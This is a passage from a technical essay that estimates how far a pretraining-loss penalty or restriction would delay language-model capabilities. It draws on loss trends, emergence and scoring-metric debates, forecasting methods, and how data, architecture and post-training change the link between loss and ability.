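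The other method uses OpenAI's loss record and needs neither E nor γ. For METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. On the earlier line, the loss falls by 0.022 nats a year, so a penalty of 0.02 nats equals about eleven months of progress. The same penalty equals only about seven weeks on the later line, where the loss falls by 0.156 nats a year. This conversion is valid only if the penalty is measured on the same code as OpenAI's losses.

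The second slope covers less than a year, so it is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR now puts the acceleration at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The rate a developer should use for the coming years depends on why progress sped up, and people disagree about that.

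The most mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud in similar terms, and Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break. The company also had more computing power than its earlier models had used, enough for several larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, while outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but considers it the default explanation.

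If gw is right, the slow years and the fast months are part of the same stretch of progress, so neither period's slope is a good guide. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 over about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year. At that average rate, a penalty of 0.02 nats is a delay of about four months.

Another explanation is that AI systems now do much of the research, in which case the fast rate could last or rise further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from an earlier METR study that AI labor has already about doubled the speed of research without running short of compute for experiments. Davidson wrote this ten days before OpenAI published its losses, so was not trying to explain the curve, and a doubling is well short of a sevenfold acceleration. Davidson also attributes some of the recent progress to AI research having become easier, for instance through reinforcement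 learning, but that comes after pretraining and can't lower a base model's loss.

Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration might also be partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured loss. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The change may be clearer at OpenAI partly because its loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account better than the others, because a backlog at OpenAI would produce a sharp break only there. If AI labor were the main cause, we would expect a similar break at both companies. The comparison is rough because the two companies measured loss on different data.

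The backlog seems to be the best supported of these explanations. A developer planning several years ahead should probably not count on making up a loss penalty of 0.02 nats in seven weeks.

### Matching loss or matching ability

All these conversions measure the delay by matched loss, which is how much compute, or time, the restricted model needs to reach the same loss as the unrestricted one. The delay can also be measured by matched ability, which compares the compute each model needs to reach the same test score. The two methods would always give the same delay if ability depended on loss alone.

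Loss and capability indexes currently show different trends at the frontier. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, nor METR's index shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers suggest, in a research note that Techkoll describes, that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning before an answer. Improving this can raise scores while loss barely changes. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning had this effect at Anthropic.

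Models with about the same pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. If those are points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 22-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year. A comparison based on pretraining loss alone would show almost none of that progress.

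Better post-training can shorten the wait for a fixed level of ability, but it does not cancel a loss penalty, because a competitor without the restriction can use the same post-training and will still have the lower loss. Ivanov fitted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models to the loss of their base models and their release dates. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). If a restriction lowered a model's score by two points, about three and a half months of progress at that rate would make up the difference.

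Comparing models at matched ability is also the only fair method when a restriction changes the training data. Suppose a developer filters out low-quality web pages. The filtered model will be worse at predicting such pages, so its loss on ordinary web text may rise even if it becomes better at answering questions. In that case, a comparison at matched loss would show a delay even though the filtered model needs less compute to reach the same ability.

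For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models by benchmark scores instead of loss. They wanted to know how much of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2025 came from better data and how much from better models. For each year, they took a published model recipe (architecture and training method), from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of text. The earliest collection is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest are far larger and include Ultra-FineWeb, which uses more sophisticated filtering. They trained models on combinations of recipes and collections, with up to 10^19 FLOPs, and tested them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice.

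At 10^19 FLOPs, the improvements in data were equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvements in models to using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent. The sum of a data effect and a model effect accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, so the model improvements did not depend on a particular dataset.

At a margin of 0.10, a constant penalty of 0.02 nats produces a delay factor of 3.5. A developer would face about the same delay by going back to the GPT-2 recipe and giving up six years of published improvements in model design. Going back to the text of 2019 would produce a delay factor more than three times as large. Restricting data could therefore cause a far longer delay than restricting architecture, at least for models this small.

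Patel and Han doubt that the same ratio holds for large models, because a small model has little capacity and so depends heavily on the text it trains on, while a large one can absorb mediocre text without much harm. They also think that compute efficiency understates what model research achieved, because many of the improvements made it possible to use more compute by preventing training from breaking down or running out of memory at large scale. A restriction that ruled out one of those improvements might have almost no effect at 10^19 FLOPs but make a run of 10^26 impossible. A factor measured on small models therefore may not hold for large ones, whether the models are matched on ability or on loss.

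Matching test scores is also noisier than matching loss, because scores vary more from run to run. This is why Patel and Han trained models from several random starting points. The method also requires tests on which both models do better than guessing, such as the easy questions in OLMES. If neither small model can do a task at all, their scores are equal at every level of compute, so matching them gives no estimate of the delay.

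## What smooth proxy metrics change

A smooth proxy metric gives partial credit. For example, it might record the probability a model puts on the right answer, which can separate two small models that both fail every question. Some researchers argue that many apparent thresholds disappear under such metrics, but the long delays don't necessarily disappear with them. A smoother score can reveal a delay earlier, and it can make the drop in performance at a given level of compute look bigger or smaller, but in the simplest cases it doesn't change the length of the delay.

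### How exact-match scoring makes progress look abrupt

Suppose the right answer to a question is ten tokens long and a model earns a point only if it gets all ten right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability p^10. At p = 0.40, it succeeds about once in 9,500 attempts. At 0.60 the success rate is about 1 in 165, at 0.80 it is 10.7%, and at 0.95 it is 60%. A family of models whose token accuracy climbs steadily from 0.40 to 0.95 will therefore seem to learn nothing for a long time and then improve quickly.

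In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported cases of emergence result from the choice of metric. They had models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer), performance improved steadily instead.

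Small tests also made the abilities look more abrupt than they were. A model that answers 1 in 9,500 questions correctly will almost always score zero on a test with a few hundred questions. When the researchers generated more questions, every model in the family beat chance even on exact match, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

The pattern extended beyond arithmetic. Jason Wei, who led the paper that defined emergent abilities, had labeled cases of emergence by hand. More than 92% of those on BIG-Bench appeared under two of its 39 metrics, exact match and the standard multiple-choice score. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. They claim only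 that some of the reported cases are artifacts, not that language models never gain abilities abruptly.

Exact-match scoring also magnifies a loss penalty. If a restriction lowers token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.78, the share of ten-token answers that are entirely right falls from 10.7% to 8.3%. That is a 22% relative drop in successes from a 2.5% relative drop in token accuracy, or a penalty of ln(0.80/0.78) = 0.025 nats per answer token. For an answer of L tokens, a penalty of δ nats per token multiplies the success rate by e^(−Lδ), so the success rate falls more for longer answers. With a token accuracy of 0.99, a model gets 37% of 100-token answers entirely right, and a penalty of 0.025 nats per token would reduce that to 3%.

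### The dispute over multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so there are no tokens to count. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the Brier score instead. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model gave the options and the ideal probabilities, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. A lower score is better. When they rescored multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump, the jumps disappeared.

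Du and colleagues, whose experiments are the main evidence for a loss threshold, object that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. On four-option questions, a model that always answers A with complete certainty is wrong three times in four, scores 2 on each wrong answer, and averages 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model's probabilities depend on the question, so only scores below 0.75 are evidence of ability.

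When Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval this way, the Brier score improved while loss was still above 2.2, but it was no better than 0.75 until loss reached the threshold. The probability of the right option also stayed at chance until then. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a threshold also remained under a probability-based score with a different family of models, both on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

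Du and colleagues also reinterpret the LaMDA result. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, because the smallest model's score on a task about Swahili proverbs is otherwise implausibly good. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The result would then be evidence for emergence rather than against it, but this depends on a guess about how the scores were plotted.

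They make a related objection to a study by Xia and colleagues, in which the perplexity of the right options fell smoothly on almost all of BIG-Bench. The perplexity of the wrong options fell too, and the two diverged only at the end of training. A model can assign higher probability to every option without getting better at choosing among them.

Each side seems to be right about the tests it examined most closely. In arithmetic, the models improved steadily, but the scoring hid it. On MMLU, the flat stretch remains even with a smoother score. The math word problems are still unsettled. Du and colleagues scored GSM8K and its Chinese translation by exact match after the model had written out its reasoning, which is the sort of scoring most likely to create a false threshold. They applied their graded measures only to the two exams, so two of the four thresholds they found at a loss of 2.2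 could be partly artifacts.

### A new score with the same delay

Even if a threshold is entirely an artifact of the scoring, the restricted model still needs extra compute to catch up. A short derivation shows that it needs the same amount under either score.

Write s(C) for the unrestricted model's score on some smooth metric at compute C, and s_r(C) for the restricted model's, and let both scores rise with compute. The unrestricted model reaches a given level, v, at compute C₀ and the restricted model reaches it at C_r, so

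s(C₀) = s_r(C_r) = v

Replace the score s with g(s), where g is any strictly increasing function. Then

g(s(C₀)) = g(s_r(C_r)) = g(v)

The two models reach the new level, g(v), at the same C₀ and C_r as before, so the delay factor, C_r/C₀, does not change. Exact match on a ten-token answer is one example, with g(s) = s^10.

The table shows what does change for an invented pair of models with token accuracies of 80% and 78% at some reference level of compute. In both, the loss on the answer's tokens shrinks toward zero in proportion to C^(−0.178), the exponent from the refit of the Chinchilla data. The restricted model's loss on those tokens is always 11% higher, so the delay factor is 1.8 in every row.

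| Compute (reference = 1) | Token accuracy, unrestricted | Token accuracy, restricted | Gap in points | Exact match, unrestricted | Exact match, restricted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 60.3% | 56.9% | 3.4 | 0.63% | 0.36% | 0.3 |
| 1/10 | 71.4% | 68.8% | 2.7 | 3.5% | 2.4% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 80.0% | 78.0% | 2.0 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 86.2% | 84.8% | 1.4 | 22.7% | 19.2% | 3.5 |
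| 100 | 90.6% | 89.6% | 1.0 | 37.4% | 33.5% | 3.9 |

As the models grow, the restriction lowers token accuracy by less and less but exact match by more and more. A developer who reports the harm in percentage points could therefore use the same two models to argue that it shrinks or grows with scale. The delay factor avoids this problem, which is a good reason to report it.

The smoother score reveals the delay at a smaller scale, where both models still fail almost every question on the pass-or-fail test. At a hundredth of the reference compute, a test of 1,000 questions would produce about six exact matches from one model and four from the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would take about 5,000 questions to make the expected gap twice its standard error. But 1,000 answers contain 10,000 tokens, and if errors on different tokens are independent, the gap in token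 accuracy is nearly five times its standard error.

Whether the abrupt score is the one that matters depends on the use. Snell and colleagues point out that in many practical settings, the measure people care about is pass-or-fail. A program with one wrong token may not run at all. For someone who needs working programs, the smooth metric is better for forecasting when a model will produce them, but it doesn't make that happen sooner.

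### When the delay depends on the score

The derivation holds only if one score is a strictly increasing function of the other and that function is the same for both models. Real tests often violate this condition.

One problem is that while scores stay at chance, there is nothing to match. Exact-match scores look flat at their floor but slope slightly, and a larger test can reveal the slope. On MMLU, Du and colleagues found no sign of a slope in the probability of the right option. If that probability is truly flat, adding questions won't help.

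A nearly flat score is also very sensitive to noise. In the top row of the table, three lucky answers in 1,000 would lift the restricted model's exact-match score from 0.36% to 0.66%, slightly above the unrestricted model's. The developer would then conclude that the restriction had sped up learning.

Average token accuracy does not determine the exact-match score, because the relation s^10 holds for one question at a time and developers usually compare averages over a whole test. A model with a token accuracy of 0.80 on every question gets 10.7% of ten-token answers right. A model with perfect accuracy on half the questions and 0.60 on the rest has the same average, but gets just over 50% of the answers right. A restriction on data could easily cause this unevenness by damaging one subject and sparing the others. The delay in average token accuracy would then differ from the delay in exact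 match, and neither would be the delay for the damaged subject.

Multiple-choice scores depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if it divides the other 0.6 evenly among three wrong options, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a model's score and its training compute.

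On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities left the rank correlations unchanged because that function is strictly increasing. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total for all listed options brings in the wrong answers, and this reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%. The Brier score did no better, and accuracy did worse. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. The errors don't cancel over many questions, because whether a shift in probability between two wrong options matters depends on how close each was to beating the right one.

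Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo all worked on this later study, which weakens their earlier advice. A graded score is not enough to make progress predictable if it still includes the wrong options. But a score that leaves them out faces the objection Du and colleagues made to Xia's study, that the probability of the right answer can rise without the model getting better at choosing it. A developer therefore needs both the probability of the right answer and a measure that includes the wrong options. Suppose a restriction leaves the right option at 0.4 but moves the rest of the probability onto one wrong option. The probability of the right answer shows no delay, while accuracy on that question drops from 1 to 0.

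### Forecasting an onset from models at chance

Fine-tuning, like partial credit, can provide early evidence of an ability. A model fine-tuned on a task rises above chance at a higher pretraining loss than one given only a few examples in its prompt, and more fine-tuning raises that threshold further. Snell and colleagues measure the threshold after different amounts of fine-tuning, fit a curve, and extrapolate it to the few examples in a prompt. This lets them predict the loss at which a model without fine-tuning will start to succeed.

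They tried this on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted the curve using only the smallest model, which was at or near chance on all four tests, then checked the forecasts against the larger two. Every forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true onset, and some were much closer.

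Snell and colleagues discarded later checkpoints to find how far below the onset the method still worked, and found that the lead was modest. On MMLU, the first model past the onset had used 4.3 times the compute of the best model that the forecast needed. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. Forecasts from still weaker models failed, a few of them badly, and on GSM8K one forecast failed between two that succeeded. OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's scores from models with a thousandth of its compute, but only on tasks where the smaller models already beat chance.

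One of their experiments closely resembles the choice a developer faces under a data restriction. The first and second versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their training text. Using checkpoints that still scored at chance on MMLU, the method correctly forecast that version 2 would pass the onset first. Fine-tuning can therefore rank two sets of training text before either model can do the task.

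Measuring how far a restriction delays an ability is harder. An error of 0.1 nats is five times as large as a loss penalty of 0.02 nats and can correspond to more than a tenfold change in compute. If the restriction removed documents on some subject, fine-tuning on practice questions about that subject may also restore some of the missing knowledge, making the restricted model look less delayed than it is. Snell and colleagues did not test very different architectures and say their method may not transfer to them.

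They also made a forecast that nobody has checked. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solve almost none of the programming problems in the APPS test. They predict that this ability will emerge at a loss about 0.15 nats below the largest model's, which corresponds to around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

### Extending a trend in scores or proxies

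Once scores are above chance, a developer can try to extrapolate the trend, but it is often irregular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) plots scores against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 (39%) followed a simple curve that one could extrapolate. As loss fell, scores on the others got worse, rose and then dropped, shot up suddenly, were very noisy, or showed no trend.

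Some of these patterns make the delay hard to define. If a score rises and then falls, it reaches the same level at two different amounts of compute. If scores get worse as loss falls, a loss penalty appears to improve them.

The 39% figure applies to one set of experiments and is not a general success rate. CommonsenseQA rose and fell in that study but improved steadily in another, which used different prompts and a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, which can also produce a flat line in other comparisons of a few small models.

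A proxy closer to the task can forecast performance better than average loss. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) run a model over written solutions to a test's problems and examine its predictions at each step. They record, for example, whether the solution's next token is among the model's top five predictions, and how uncertain the model is. They average each of ten such measures in eight ways, which gives 80 proxies. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give a high probability to the crucial steps of a solution.

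The researchers ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard tests that included competition mathematics and graduate-level science. On tests not used to choose the proxies, a weighted combination of proxies had a mean rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' true scores, compared with 0.54 for the best single proxy and 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. In another experiment, the researchers used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to rank 25 sets of training text by how well a 1-billion-parameter model would perform after training on each. The proxies were as accurate as testing the models directly and used about one ten-thousandth of the compute. They also roughly halved the error when early checkpoints were used to forecast scores at up to 18 times the compute.

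A perfect rank correlation would make accuracy a strictly increasing function of the proxy, so both would give the same delay. At 0.81, the proxy ranks some pairs of models in the wrong order. These errors are most likely between nearly equal models, as a restricted model and its unrestricted counterpart usually are. The results on training text are more encouraging for a developer, because the models compared there differ only in their data. Even so, a correct ranking doesn't show how far behind a model is.

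### Watching for an internal precursor

Some abilities have a known precursor inside the network. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "Mrs. Okafor" appeared earlier in a text, a model with this ability predicts "Okafor" after the next "Mrs." Before a model can do this, it usually develops a previous-token head, a component that gives each position in the text information about the token just before it.

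Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor reached a set strength a median of 975 steps earlier, and its timing predicted the order in which the runs gained the ability almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977). A loss threshold chosen with hindsight predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning. Partial progress in the models' behavior before the jump was unrelated to its timing (correlation −0.03), so at least in this setting, a smooth measure of behavior that was already rising could not forecast the onset.

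The rule then passed two blind tests. Howe fixed a forecast interval 300 steps wide in advance. It contained the onset in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new language.

The precursor gave false alarms in a test Howe designed to make it fail. The test used a third language, in which the precursor was useful for predicting text even without induction. Howe trained ten models on this language, and the precursor appeared in all ten even though none of them could acquire induction. An alarm that required both the precursor and partial progress in behavior avoided these false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

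The interval between precursor and ability also changed with the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, more than doubled it. The ratio of the two times varied less. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the way to the ability's onset (range 74% to 90%).

If that fraction is the same with and without a restriction, the ratio of the two alarm times equals the delay factor. Over the range Howe observed, this estimate could be off by about 20%. But the warning comes late, since the ability appears at 1.19 times the alarm's compute, whereas fine-tuning gave a fourfold lead on MMLU. A restriction might also block the ability and leave its precursor intact, as happened in the third language, so the precursor would show no delay even though the ability never arrives. Howe tested only one ability in very small models,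 and nobody has identified a precursor for most abilities that matter to developers.

### Estimating a delay from small runs

A developer is in the best position when both small models already show graded progress on an ability. The developer can train pairs of models at several sizes, record the log-probability of each complete right answer, and find the compute at which each model reaches various levels of it. For multiple-choice questions, the developer should also record the probabilities of the wrong options. Comparing the models subject by subject guards against the problem with averages.

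The change in the delay from one level to the next is as informative as the delay itself. If the score depends only on loss, a delay factor that rises from 1.3 to 1.8 over a fiftyfold increase in compute suggests a constant loss penalty, while a rise to only 1.5 suggests a lower scaling exponent and much shorter delays later on. Distinguishing 1.5 from 1.8 takes several runs at each size, because the onset varied by a factor of 1.3 among Howe's runs that differed only in seed.

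Poor tuning alone could produce a delay. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. A developer who has spent years tuning the standard design and a week tuning the restricted one will probably overestimate the restriction's loss penalty, and some of that penalty may disappear at larger scales.

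If both models are at chance on every graded score, fine-tuning can show which is likely to gain the ability first, and perhaps reveal a very large delay, but it cannot rule out that the slower model will need several times as much compute. If fine-tuning doesn't lift either model above chance and nobody knows of a precursor to the ability, small runs cannot put an upper limit on the delay.

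## Why models with equal loss can differ in ability

A language model that never outputs the letter Z would give every Z in the test text a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z would make the model's average loss infinite, yet the model could still prove theorems and write working programs. Ivanov uses this example to show how a company could keep its model's perplexity artificially high if rules limited how low it could go, and suspects that subtler tricks of the same kind exist.

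In a milder version of the example, one token in 200 contains a Z, and the restricted model's loss on those tokens is 4 nats higher than the unrestricted model's. The two models do equally well on all other tokens (these numbers are invented). The restricted model's average loss is then 0.02 nats higher, which looks like an ordinary loss penalty. For an ability whose threshold lies 0.05 nats above the irreducible loss, the delay formula gives an 18-fold delay. In reality, algebra would not be delayed at all, though the delay for spelling "zebra" could be enormous.

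So ability doesn't depend on loss alone, contrary to the first premise of the delay argument. Loss might still predict ability well for some kinds of change to a model and badly for others. Du and colleagues held the training text, tokenizer and architecture fixed. A restriction usually changes at least one of these, which could move the threshold.

### How a moving threshold changes the delay

Let s be the distance that a restriction moves the threshold, so that the restricted model gains the ability at a loss of η + s. With a constant loss penalty, δ, the delay factor becomes

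((η − E)/(η − E + s − δ))^(1/γ)

Only the difference between s and δ matters, so a 0.02-nat rise in the threshold cancels a penalty of the same size, and a 0.02-nat fall has the same effect as doubling the penalty. The table gives delay factors for a 0.02-nat penalty, with γ at 0.178. A factor below 1 means the restricted model gains the ability first.

| Shift in the threshold, s (nats) | Margin of 0.20 nats | Margin of 0.10 nats | Margin of 0.05 nats |
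|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| +0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.01 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 18 |
| −0.01 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 170 |
| −0.02 | 3.5 | 18 | 8,400 |
| −0.04 | 7.4 | 170 | Never |

A developer who compares only two models' losses learns δ but not s. At a margin of 0.05 nats, a shift of 0.01 nats changes an 18-fold delay to a 3.5-fold or 170-fold delay, depending on the shift's direction.

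### Training data and architecture

The best evidence on what moves the threshold comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They compared the loss of more than 6,000 checkpoints on ordinary text with their loss on the right answers to nine tests, including MMLU and ARC. They then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether this relationship changed.

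The researchers trained two kinds of model, Llama and Mamba, each with about 400 million parameters. Llama is a transformer, which can directly access every earlier token, while Mamba is a state-space model, which carries forward a compressed summary of the earlier text. The researchers also included models that other developers had published.

Models trained on the same text fell on nearly the same curve, even when one used the Llama architecture and the other used Mamba. The tokenizer made only a minor difference, and model size, context length and optimizer settings made little or none. Changing the training text shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection shifted it slightly.

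Du and colleagues suggested making losses comparable by testing every model on the same public text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did essentially this, using FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They measured loss per byte of text so that the choice of tokenizer would not distort it. Models with different training text still fell on different curves, so the differences did not come only from how loss was measured.

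The curve has a simple form:

L_task = E_task + K·(L − E)^κ

L is the loss on ordinary text and L_task is the loss on the right answers to a test. E and E_task are the lowest values that the two losses can reach with a given training text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Suppose an ability appears once L_task falls to some level, λ. Solving for L gives the threshold in terms of ordinary loss:

η = E + ((λ − E_task)/K)^(1/κ)

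The threshold therefore depends on the training text, because the text determines the constants. Take K and κ to be 1, E to be 1.80, E_task to be 0.50 and λ to be 0.60 (all invented). The threshold is then 1.90, which leaves a margin of 0.10 nats. Now consider two restrictions on data that both raise E by 0.02:

- One removes documents that have nothing to do with the test. E_task stays at 0.50, the threshold rises to 1.92, and the ability arrives with no delay.
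- The other removes documents that help with the test, so E_task rises to 0.54. The threshold falls to 1.88 and the delay factor is 18. If E_task had risen to 0.60, the ability would never have arrived.

The two restricted models would have exactly the same loss on ordinary text at every level of compute, so a developer could tell them apart only by also measuring loss on the test answers.

Loss should be a better guide to the effects of restricting architecture, since architecture barely moved the curve. In their work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues rely on what they call the "perplexity-capability correspondence" to judge model designs by loss. They make the strong claim that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities as long as the training data stay fixed. They expect research on data to need different methods.

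The evidence for the correspondence is limited because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on the right answer without checking whether the model would choose that answer over the wrong ones. Their Mamba model followed the curve smoothly on ARC Challenge even though its accuracy never rose above chance. Two architectures could therefore lie on the same curve and still differ in when their accuracy starts to rise. The test questions are also short, so they would probably not reveal that an architecture can't read long documents.

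Mixture-of-experts models, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not include in their comparison, are a plausible exception. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Adding experts lets a model store more facts without using more computation per token. Knowing more facts lowers the loss on ordinary text, so a mixture-of-experts model might match the loss of a standard model that does more computation at every step. It would probably then do well on factual questions and worse on problems that take several steps of reasoning. It would need to reach a lower loss before it could solve those problems, and the delay would be longer than its loss suggests.

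### Higher loss, better results after fine-tuning

A training setting can also raise loss yet improve the finished model. Han, Bordt and colleagues (*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, 2026) studied weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. Developers usually set it to 0.1. The researchers compared how models pretrained with different values performed after fine-tuning on tasks such as math and medical questions.

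In one group, each model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 140 tokens per parameter, seven times the usual recommendation for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. The loss after pretraining was 2.609 with weight decay at 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3, and 2.706 at 1.0. After fine-tuning, both models with higher loss did noticeably better on reasoning tasks than the model with the lowest loss, and the model with weight decay at 0.3 did best.

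The loss penalties here are 0.012 and 0.098 nats. The model with the larger penalty was ahead at the same compute, although by the delay argument it should have acquired at least some abilities much later. It performed as if its loss threshold had risen by more than the penalty.

This result and that of Mayilvahanan and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested weight decay among other optimizer settings and found that these hardly mattered, but they tested base models, while Han and colleagues tested models after fine-tuning. Two base models with the same training text and the same loss may perform about equally well, yet one may learn more from further training.

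Han and colleagues suggest some reasons for the difference. When models were trained with more weight decay, a simple classifier could more easily identify a text's topic or tone from their internal activity, so fine-tuning may have had better-organized information to work with. These models also overfitted less, so their loss on new text was closer to their loss on training text.

The effect may not hold for the largest models. At 4 billion parameters, the largest size Han and colleagues trained, the same weight decay gave both the lowest loss and the best results after fine-tuning. But they used only 20 tokens per parameter at that size, so this isn't a direct comparison. Across all the groups, lower loss tended to go with better results, and they say a markedly lower loss may matter more than ease of fine-tuning in very large models with long training runs. They used supervised fine-tuning,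 in which a model imitates worked examples, and did not test reinforcement learning.

### The same loss with more reinforcement learning

Commercial models show much larger differences at equal loss. In response to OpenAI's loss record, Kaplan compared several of OpenAI's models on an index of capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
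|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that this difference arose after pretraining. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3, even though its loss is 0.026 nats lower.

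Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the research group, Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 therefore can't be converted into months at the public index's pace.

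The table allows a rough comparison of the effects of pretraining and post-training. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, loss fell by 0.028 nats and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, a loss penalty of 0.02 nats would lower the score by about 7 points, less than half of what o1 gained over GPT-4o at equal loss. This rate comes from only two models, and some of the 10 points may have come from better post-training in GPT-4.5.

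Ivanov's estimate for open-weight reasoning models rests on more evidence. It covers 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Base-model loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores on the public index. Ivanov found that scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight reasoning models improved overall.

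If the same were true of closed models, a cap on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov thinks it is far from certain that closed models would behave this way, especially if a cap left companies with no other way to improve them.

The 52% estimate combines the effects of better post-training and better-chosen training data. A newer base model with the same loss as an older one has probably trained on different text, perhaps with more math and science, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results suggest that this alone would change its scores. The estimate also comes from few models, and release date and loss are hard to separate if newer models usually have lower loss. When Ivanov used models from only one company, the figure changed more, but it stayed within the margin of error.

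### Using more output

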